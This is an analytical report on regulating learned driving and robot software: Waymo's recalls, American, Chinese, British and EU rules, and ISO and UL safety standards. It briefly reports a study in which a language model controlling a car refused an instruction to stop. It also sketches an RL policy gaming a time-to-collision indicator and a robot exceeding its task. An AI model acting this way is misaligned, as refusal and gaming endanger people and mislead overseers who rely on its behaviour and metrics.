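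The calculation assumes that the cars met as many stopped buses as before and that the authorities were equally likely to cite them. Citations also undercount incidents, since the first known incident did not lead to one. The cars have probably received further releases since November 2025, so the quiet months may reflect the performance of a later version. NHTSA has requested the number of incidents for each software version and the number of encounters with stopped buses, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

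### Whether to keep driving in the meantime

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

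Even if that record is accurate, it is a poor answer to the district. Pedestrian crashes of every sort are weak evidence of how often a car passes a loading school bus, which is a rare situation with children close by. The fair comparison is with human drivers who meet a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures.

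Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objects that outsiders had no say in Waymo's decision to keep operating. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief, who said the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anybody can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

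Waymo responded more cautiously to another fault five months later. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict operation at times and places where a car was likely to meet a flooded fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It then recalled 3,791 systems while it was still developing the permanent fix.

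The restriction reduced the danger without anyone having to prove that new software worked. It also makes the refusal in Austin harder to defend, because school hours are more predictable than floods. A company that can exclude flooded roads in a day could probably exclude the streets around school buses for two periods a day. Service would have been worse, including for families who wanted a ride to school.

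A third recall, in July 2026, involved cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the school-bus and construction-zone cases, a reasonable aim (keeping out of the way, avoiding a hazard) overrode a more important one. Testing each aim separately would miss this. For learned behaviour, testing works better when it creates situations where two aims conflict and varies the details, such as whether the waiting car appears to block the bus.

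### New American guidance

NHTSA opened a revision of its voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. The last edition dates from 2017, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*, and the agency plans to publish draft chapters for comment before combining them. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the plan lists chapters on safety management, safety cases, remote assistance, testing and "post-deployment enhancement". Comments close on 31 July 2027 at the earliest. The enhancement chapter could explain when a new software version needs fresh evidence, but companies would not have to follow it.

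Binding rules on driving behaviour will take longer. In March, NHTSA (2026) described to Congress research into assessing how automated vehicles drive, but the new rulemakings it listed concerned lights, wipers, defrosters and gear selectors in vehicles without manual controls. In July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asking Congress that month for mandatory safety management systems. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that his department's September strategy creates no new duties and that NHTSA will continue to rely on defect investigations, recalls and crash reports.

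NHTSA also scheduled a November workshop on speeding up recalls and getting more owners to complete them, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Delay and low completion are the usual problems when millions of private owners have to bring in their cars. But Waymo had completed its school-bus recall before filing it, and the question was whether the remedy worked.

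### Approval before release in China

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars and over-the-air updates in February 2025. Carmakers must file an update with the ministry before sending it to vehicles. If the update changes the main technical parameters of an approved product, the carmaker must first amend the approval. Updates to automated driving functions need the ministry's permission. A carmaker that uses an update to remove a defect must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. In April 2025 the ministry told carmakers to test their driver-assistance systems fully and stop exaggerating what the systems can do.

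Under these rules, Waymo would have needed permission for both the August release and the November fix. An examiner might have caught the fault before the software reached the street, but this is far from certain, because Waymo's own engineers knew the software much better and still released it. To find the fault, the examiner would have needed to test the new predictions together with the old feature for clearing the way, in front of a school bus. The fix would also have had to wait, unless the ministry had a fast route for urgent corrections.

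A new mandatory national standard for automated driving in China was complete and going through approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). The standard follows the core of GTR No. 26 and adds standardised test scenarios. It also sets more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operational design domain.

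The first approvals, in December 2025, kept that domain very small. The ministry allowed two Level 3 models onto public roads. One, from Changan, could drive itself only in a single lane of congested traffic at up to 50 km/h, on specified expressways in Chongqing. The other, from Arcfox, could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated Beijing highways. These limits make an update easier to check, because the new version has fewer situations to handle, but they also restrict what the company can learn from driving on public roads before it applies for a larger domain.

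### Continuing duties in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines initial authorisation with duties that continue afterwards. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The safety principles used to make that decision must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

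Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture. This entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test after authorisation. To defend an update, the company would have to show that the version now on the road still meets the standard, even if the original version was safe.

The Act lets the government demand information, order a company to correct a problem, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government can act when a self-driving vehicle commits a traffic infraction, even if there has been no crash. It must also monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and report on it every year. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

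Most of this depends on regulations that ministers have to make. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it would put the full regime in place in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no company has yet had to ensure that an authorised vehicle still meets the test through a series of updates. The hardest question, still unanswered, is how much evidence the government will want after each update, since a duty to remain safe doesn't by itself specify which tests a company should repeat.

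### What the International Transport Forum recommends

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, drew on a 2023 expert meeting for *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), which makes five recommendations. The school-bus case is a useful test of them.

It recommends that governments start from shared principles such as safety, fairness and human oversight, and adopt the "Safe System" approach. This approach assumes that drivers, human or automated, will make mistakes, and tries to prevent those mistakes from killing or seriously injuring people. Comparisons between automated and human driving should be like for like and account for changes in who bears the risk. A regulator would therefore need to check not only Waymo's overall pedestrian record but also how its cars perform around school buses, and whether children face more danger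 there even if pedestrians in general face less.

The forum also recommends that developers be able to explain how an AI system reaches specific decisions, and that outsiders be able to verify its training data. It argues that explanations ensure that known risks do not return. The school-bus case gives reason to doubt this, because explaining one failure doesn't rule out a different failure with the same result. Waymo explained the original fault clearly enough to correct it, but its cars still passed buses, at least once for a different reason.

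The forum makes a stronger recommendation on reporting, which is to require companies to report safety-relevant incidents, along with the distance driven and the conditions. Near misses may be relevant too, and such a system should include events like a car passing a loading school bus without hitting anybody. The forum also wants formal procedures, as in aviation, to make every company learn from an incident, so that other robotaxi operators would have to check their own cars for the same fault.

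For testing, it recommends scenarios that authorities keep updating and randomising, because manufacturers may otherwise design systems to pass a known set. China's standardised scenarios will have the same problem if they stay fixed, especially if developers also train on them. Finally, it recommends making roads easier for machines to read, with clear markings and digital communication. A school bus that broadcast its status could have answered the Waymo car's question in January, although the car would also have needed a safe response if the signal failed.

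None of the five recommendations sets a threshold for assessing updated software again.

### Speed of improvement and public risk

Companies have a good argument for acting only after a problem appears, because reviewing updates before release can delay many useful corrections to catch one bad one. The objection is that the public tests each release without having agreed to. The August 2025 update introduced a new danger on streets where the previous version had behaved properly.

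Which concern is greater depends on how often updates introduce faults and how long those faults last. Suppose a fraction $q$ of releases introduces a dangerous fault that causes $h$ incidents a week for $T$ weeks. A review catches the fault with probability $p$, but delays every release by $D$ weeks. If an average release otherwise prevents $b$ incidents a week, review reduces the total number of incidents when

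$$p\,q\,h\,T > b\,D$$

In an invented example, one release in ten causes five incidents a week for nine weeks. A review that catches half of the faulty releases prevents, on average, 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 9 = 2.25 incidents per release. If the average release prevents one incident a week, each week of review allows one incident that the release would have prevented, so the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.25 weeks. If the company finds faults sooner and restricts operation within three weeks, the limit falls to about five days.

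Prompt restrictions therefore weaken the case for prior approval, at least for faults that show up quickly. But some faults take years to appear. The recalled flood-prone systems dated back to March 2022, four years before the incident that led Waymo to act. When a fault takes that long to appear, $T$ is large and a test before release is worth much more, provided the test covers that fault.

The formula also counts every incident equally and does not show who is exposed to the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and get most of the benefit, while children at a bus stop are exposed without having chosen it. In Austin, the school district that spoke for those children could make requests of the company but could not compel it to act. A reasonable compromise would let companies release corrections quickly but allow a public authority to suspend operation around a known hazard until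 the company produces evidence that the correction works. Britain's power to vary or suspend an authorisation could serve this purpose once it applies.

The United States has begun something similar for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In July 2026 NHTSA let it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under operational authorisations that the agency can change and expand as the technology matures, according to Hunton. NHTSA could impose that condition because Zoox needed an exemption for its vehicle, which does not meet eight equipment standards, including those for wipers, mirrors and brakes. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car that meets those standards needs no exemption, regardless of how its software drives.

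## Automotive safety standards and machine learning

No American federal standard covers how a car drives, so developers who want written guidance on driving software must use voluntary standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 with harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 with AI. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, deals with the safety case for the whole product. All four can apply to the same function, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning fits each one badly at a different step.

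In a hypothetical car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, a detector trained on labelled images locates the pedestrian, as in SMIRK. The carmaker has trained a policy by RL in simulation to decide when and how hard to brake, instead of writing a fixed rule. Ordinary software then passes the command to the brakes.

### Faults and hazard grades

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns the risk from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes the usual method, in which engineers model the system, work out what each component fault would cause, and remove or contain the dangerous ones. In its example, a faulty memory chip might stop the car from braking for a pedestrian or make it brake hard on an empty road.

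Engineers grade each hazard on three scales:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never arises | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Under 90% can |
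| 4 | (none) | Over 10% of driving time | (none) |

Together the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. When no grade is zero, the sum of the three numbers gives the level. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

If a failure to brake could kill (S3), pedestrians step in front of the car in under 1 per cent of driving time (E2), and nine in ten drivers would brake for themselves (C2), the ratings add up to 7, which is ASIL A. A robotaxi has no driver to brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to ASIL B. If the robotaxi then moves to a city centre where people are in its path more than 10 per cent of the time, the level rises to ASIL D. An update that only extends the operational design domain can therefore make the existing development evidence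 too weak, even if the driving policy stays the same.

The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the software. They break each safety goal into requirements, assign these to units of software, and trace them to code and tests. If an engineer has coded the rule "brake fully when the time to collision is under 1.2 seconds", a reviewer can find the line that implements it. An RL policy has no such line because its braking behaviour depends on thousands or millions of parameters at once, so the reviewer can trace the requirement only as far as the network.

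Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, is also much less useful for neural networks. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, performing nearly the same operations for every camera image, so a set of tests could execute every line without including a pedestrian.

ISO 26262 allows changes after release if engineers first analyse their impact. For a change to brake electronics, that analysis may well show that the old test results are still valid, but engineers have to retest a retrained policy in full.

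### Harm without a fault

A car can also hit someone when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses harm from functional insufficiencies, such as a sensor's limited range or a detector's poor performance at dusk, and from foreseeable misuse by a driver.

A triggering condition is a situation that exposes an insufficiency, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. Engineers search for triggering conditions, then improve the design or restrict where the car may operate. They repeat this until they can argue that the conditions they have not found are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

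RL fits this approach better than it fits ISO 26262, because a badly designed reward is an insufficiency in the specification. If the reward penalises harsh braking too heavily, the policy may learn to delay braking for a pedestrian who might step back. An analysis of faults would miss this problem because no component has failed.

It's much harder to know when to stop searching for unknown dangerous conditions. Burton and McDermid point out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting numerical criteria for deciding that few enough unknown conditions remain. Statistics can help a little. Suppose testers record 100 dangerous events in a million miles, and 12 of them involve a condition that occurred only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 12 per cent of the next events, or roughly 12 in the next million miles, will involve a condition nobody has seen before.

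After retraining, that estimate no longer holds. The new policy may handle low sun but make the vehicle hesitate beside parked vans, which caused no problems under the old policy. The list of known conditions is still a good source of tests, but its length is a poor guide to how many conditions remain for the new policy.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 does have an annex on "implications for machine learning", which Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists among the relevant documents. The standards therefore give an engineer with a reinforcement learning policy a general method and some advice on learned components, but nothing specific to the type of network.

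Burton and McDermid limit their regulatory proposals to machine learning that performs specific tasks within a well-defined context. They exclude end-to-end systems, which they say need much more research and public debate. They also argue that a system able to adapt its own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open settings. That objection does not necessarily apply to in-service RL, because a car can keep changing its policy while the reward set by its engineers stays fixed.

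### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among experts than a full standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in production road vehicles, so a delivery robot would need robot standards instead. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained models and the AI system around them, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete function and the parts that contain no AI. In the braking example, the detector and the policy come under ISO/PAS 8800, and the brake electronics come under ISO 26262.

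ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers do that for the whole vehicle under the older standards or under ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems whose Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. They then derive requirements for the AI from several inputs. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists among these inputs the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space, desired properties of the AI, and insufficiencies found during operation.

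The input space for the pedestrian detector would cover people's size, clothing and speed, along with the light and weather. The dataset must represent that space. Comparing the two would reveal that a dataset lacked skateboarders, but only if the definition of the input space included them.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that machine learning shifts the focus of safety work from how engineers implement the software to their data and tools. It also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for Level 3 systems. SMIRK's developers, who borrowed their accuracy target, had the same problem.

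### Where reinforcement learning falls

Reinforcement learning is within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The document is "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions", according to its introduction. Its scope clause adds that it focuses "primarily on a subclass of AI methods defined as machine learning (ML)" and leaves out the details of particular methods.

However, most of the detailed guidance suits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. The clause on deriving AI safety requirements includes a long section on supervised machine learning, and another clause covers datasets from requirements to maintenance. No heading in the table of contents mentions reinforcement learning.

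The braking policy has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. Engineers could treat the situations that arose in training as a dataset and check how well those situations cover the input space, but this coverage changes as the policy learns. Once the policy has learned to slow down beside parked cars, for example, it gets little further practice at braking from full speed there. A sensible check would therefore count how often each situation occurred both over the whole run and late in training.

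The scope clause also excludes "specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods" and the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle. These exclusions appear to cover Waymo's Critic and its generated simulations, although the Driver learns from both. Developers may still use the document as a reference for AI outside the vehicle where no other guidance exists, and one clause covers confidence in the tools that support AI development.

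Standards can also exclude RL by accident. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. An earlier edition included an objective about tolerating inputs that differ from the "training, test and verification data". The working group changed this wording to "training inputs", which an RL system also has, because it realised the original implied supervised learning. The group still does not consider its objectives proven in use.

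According to Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to RL in its treatment of value alignment. The specification defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and people's intentions for the system. It covers the subject in a few short sections and suggests "reward modelling" as one method. Feakins and colleagues take this to include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers further train a model using people's judgements of its outputs.

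Feakins and colleagues also tested four large language models in an open-source system that turns spoken commands into vehicle controls. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some of the models that perform better on other tasks took many seconds to answer, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. Feakins and colleagues link the refusal to excessive caution from the model's general training. If they are right, a reward that suits conversation can produce dangerous behaviour in a car, and a carmaker that buys the model usually cannot control that reward.

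### Retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

The specification devotes a clause to measures during operation, including collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. One heading, "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", lists the steps in the order that release-cycle retraining follows.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" in the same life cycle. This could refer to learning in service, but it probably does not, because the heading puts validation before deployment.

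ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered two parts of a planned full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 is to cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 is to cover general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. RL could have its own part, but ISO has not announced one in either project.

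DIN, the German standards body, lists two supporting reports that began in June 2026. They are *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The UN's informal working group on AI heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 the same month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the specification may influence regulators before the full standard is ready.

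### Classifying AI by how far existing methods apply

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives a way to decide whether ordinary safety methods are enough for AI in any industry. One of its two classifications, the usage level, describes what the AI does. At levels A1 and A2 the AI is part of a safety-related system, but it can make decisions automatically only at A1, the level that would apply to the braking policy. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.

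The technology class describes how well existing safety standards transfer to the AI:

- In Class I, engineers can apply existing standards as they are. ISO gives the example of AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient.
- In Class II, existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and find additional methods to achieve them.
- In Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

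The class depends on the task as well as the algorithm. Suppose a small braking policy receives only the distance to an obstacle, which can take 1,000 values, and the closing speed, which can take 400. An engineer can test all 400,000 combinations on a laptop. If the same training algorithm produces a policy that brakes directly from camera images, exhaustive testing is impossible, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions.

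The small policy could reasonably be Class I or II. The camera policy might be Class II if engineers put a barrier filter behind it and can show that the filter's distance estimates are reliable. A policy that keeps learning in service on public roads looks much more like Class III, since the properties that engineers verified may no longer hold after the next change to its parameters. These placements are judgements, and developers have an incentive to choose the lower class.

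ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements and validation methods for AI in safety functions. A joint working group formed in late 2023 to write it, and the National Academies report lists it as a draft. The committee expects future standards in several industries to build on it, including revisions of ISO 26262.

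### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 starts from the safety case and leaves developers more freedom in how they build the product. According to UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*, the standard covers machine learning and "non-deterministic algorithms", and companies can use it for certification or to assess themselves. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* says that the standard identifies weaknesses of deep networks, such as vulnerability to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

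A safety argument suits RL because the developer can use any relevant evidence, including tests of the trained policy or a proof about a filter. After a policy update, the argument's structure helps show which claims need new evidence. The claim that the brakes can stop the car within a certain distance still holds, but the claim that the policy starts braking early enough needs new tests, as does any claim that relied on how the old policy approached crossings. The weak step is judging whether the argument is good enough, particularly when the company assesses itself.

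UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements that the developer tracks while its vehicles are in use to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Suppose the safety case for the braking function assumes that fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 approaches faster than 5 metres per second. If the fleet records three in 1,000 after electric scooters become popular, the assumption no longer holds and the developer should act before anyone is hurt.

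In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of safety indicators to the UN's drafting group for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, and leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. The test measured how well indicators based on time and distance separated crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

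The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each metric separated crashes from normal driving. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883. This means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the crash would have the more dangerous headway about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832.

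That result is useful, but headway is still not a good alarm for individual events. An AUC of 0.88 corresponds roughly to a threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches would produce eight correct warnings and about 200,000 false ones.

Leading indicators are more useful for comparing versions, because near misses are common enough to count. Suppose the old version has 200 very short times to collision per million miles and the new one has 20 per cent more. At the 175,000 miles a week driven in the staged release described earlier, cars with the new version would record 42 events in the first week instead of 35, which could easily be chance. After six weeks the totals would be 252 and 210, a difference nearly three times the usual random variation. A regulator could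 see that the update had changed the car's behaviour long before there were enough serious crashes to show it.

It is harder to tell whether the update had made the car more dangerous. The SHRP2 drivers were human, and short gaps are dangerous for people partly because they react slowly and look away. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second may be safe at a gap that would be reckless for a person. The Commission's plan to collect more field data should help if it includes automated vehicles.

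A safety indicator can also become misleading if developers include it in the RL reward. Suppose a regulator counts how often the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A policy penalized for going below that threshold may learn to stay at 1.6 seconds, which would reduce the count to nearly zero but hardly improve safety. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some indicators or their thresholds out of training, or by asking for the whole distribution of values.

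Neither of the Commission's indicators would have detected the Waymo school-bus fault, because a car can pass a loading bus when the road ahead is empty. That hazard needs a separate indicator, such as the figures on stopped buses that NHTSA requested.

### The divide between the two professions

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that machine learning and safety engineering differ in their methods, standards and cultures, and that the two fields must reconcile these differences before learned components can reach their potential. Its main example compares results on a well-known image test with the error rate of $10^{-9}$ that safety engineers commonly expect. The best result it cites is 97.0 per cent accuracy, which leaves an error rate of 3 per cent, 30 million times the rate safety engineers expect.

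The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a system can mislabel one image without failing dangerously. The committee says that engineers should design systems that are safer than their learned parts, for instance by adding radar. If six sensors each missed 3 per cent of pedestrians and the misses were independent, the chance of all six missing the same pedestrian would be below $10^{-9}$. But misses are rarely independent. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is hidden from every sensor, adding sensors can't bring the miss rate below that.

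Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports how two committee members explained the divide between machine learning and safety engineering. Thomas Dietterich said that machine learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The standard RL objective is also an average, and even the usual safety constraints in RL limit an expected cost. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain to make a system safe, while machine learning aims for models that work everywhere.

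A company can combine these two design philosophies by training on every road it can simulate and seeking approval for only a few. The self-play experiments with more maps suggest that training broadly can improve safety.

ISO's experts concede much of the committee's point. They write in their introduction that, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, they offer principles for an assurance argument that each project must write, and an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Every developer must therefore work out how to get from 97 per cent to an acceptable failure rate, and every assessor must decide whether the attempt succeeded. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) favours UL 4600-style safety cases but argues that they are not enough without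 a new integrity level designed for AI. Such a level would at least give assessors a common scale.

In the National Academies chapter on standards, the committee also calls for measures that a voluntary standard can't deliver. It thinks manufacturers should demonstrate safety before broad use, rather than leave investigators to examine it after accidents. It wants an independent body to analyse incidents in the field, and processes "enforcing upgrades of deployed systems" to remove the causes. It says existing rules for field updates will have to expand to cover the maintenance of learned components. Compulsory upgrades would make that expansion urgent, because an authority that orders a company to retrain its braking policy also needs a quick way to judge the result.

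## European rules for machines and robots with self-evolving behaviour

European machinery law goes further than the voluntary automotive standards, because it mentions machines that learn and requires independent assessment of some of them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers products from circular saws to warehouse robots, and separately sold safety components, including software. Cars fall outside it because they have their own approval law.

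The strictest assessment applies to safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase. The phrase clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning in service, but people disagree about whether it also covers a frozen model, which is much more common.

### Which products need an independent assessment

The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. In a warehouse robot, braking for a worker is a safety function, but deciding which pallet to fetch normally isn't.

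Six categories of product must undergo third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, and two of them involve learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that are sold separately. The other is machinery with a self-evolving safety function built in, for which the assessor examines only the learning system.

The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body studies the technical documentation and a representative specimen. Under unit verification it checks each machine, and under full quality assurance it approves the manufacturer's quality system.

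All three are awkward for robots that learn in service. A specimen stops being representative once the robots in a fleet have each learned something different, and a check on an individual robot covers only its state on that day. Approving the quality system works better when robots change, but it has the same weakness as the Dutch proposal for cars, since the auditor may never examine the model that is running.

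Manufacturers assess most other machinery themselves. For products on an intermediate list, which includes devices that detect people, they may do this without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### What the law requires of a machine that learns

Every product must meet the regulation's essential requirements, whoever assesses it. Some of these requirements apply specifically to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

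Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a conventional program can compare the robot's position with a map and stop it at the edge. The task is harder to define. Suppose a robot trained by RL learns to reach a shelf sooner by pushing an abandoned trolley aside. It has stayed within the permitted area, but whether it has exceeded its task depends on how the manufacturer described that task. If the description were as vague as "move goods around the warehouse", the limit would restrict very little.

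Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year so that an authority can check compliance. The regulation does not specify how detailed the data must be. A learned stop function that makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day would make 144 million decisions in a year of 250 working days. Storing a 100-byte entry for each decision would take about 14 gigabytes, and storing a 100-kilobyte image for each would take about 14 terabytes. The 100-byte entries could show that the model detected nobody, but an investigator would probably need the images to work out why.

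A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. The log is useful for faults that take a long time to appear, such as the one that let Waymo's cars drive into floodwater, because the decision data from the early years would be gone by then.

It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to maintain its inherent safety. Stopping a robot prevents immediate harm but leaves what it has learned unchanged. For a robot that learns in service, the manufacturer could store the last tested parameters and restore them when something goes wrong. If the tested version already had the fault, the manufacturer would have to retrain the model instead, and Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a correction can leave part of the problem unfixed.

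Another requirement covers all control systems and comes closest to a ban on in-service learning. It forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a machine with a learned stopping function might keep braking for the plastic strips that hang in a warehouse doorway. If it learns to ignore the strips, it may also learn to ignore a worker standing behind them, so the regulation would forbid that change. A stopping function that could only learn to brake earlier, and never later than a fixed limit, would be much more likely to comply.

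Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must also assess foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. In practice, the manufacturer has to set limits on the learning in advance and show that all behaviour within those limits is safe. This is feasible for a braking distance that varies between two values, but very hard for a policy whose parameters can all change.

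Authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, so a file of several million network parameters does not qualify. The documentation of autonomous machinery must also describe, where appropriate, the data, development, testing and validation behind safety operations that rely on sensors. This requirement is more useful for an RL policy. A good description would include the reward and the simulator, although the regulation mentions neither.

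### Whether a frozen model counts

On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can change after sale. The regulation's wording supports this reading well. The duty to assess an "intended evolution" concerns hazards that might arise during the machine's life, and a frozen model doesn't evolve during that time. The category also already requires machine learning, so the word "self-evolving" would be redundant if it covered every trained model.

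Pierrick Balaire, a director at the testing and certification company Intertek, defends the broad reading in an article published by Cristal Standards (2025). He argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from learning itself, whenever it took place, and he explicitly includes RL systems that are "frozen" after training. He cites "expert interpretations" without naming any. His company sells AI assurance, so it would benefit if more products needed assessment.

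A better argument for the broad reading comes from the European Union's regulation itself. A product belongs on the strictest list if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. A frozen neural network that decides when to brake for people could easily meet both conditions. The narrow reading would also reserve the strictest assessment for a very rare kind of product, since the companies described earlier retrain between releases.

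The narrow reading fits the wording better and the broad one fits the purpose better, so a manufacturer cannot safely rely on either. An assessment that turns out to be unnecessary wastes time and money, but if the manufacturer sells machines without one that turns out to be compulsory, authorities may order it to correct the problem or withdraw the machines.

The dispute matters less for a person detector sold separately. Even if a frozen detector is not self-evolving, it is still on the intermediate list, so its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body only under harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that harmonised standards addressing AI under the regulation are not yet available, so a notified body will probably have to assess the detector for now, whichever reading is correct. When a robot maker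 builds the same detector into its own robot, however, the narrow reading could allow the maker to assess the whole robot itself.

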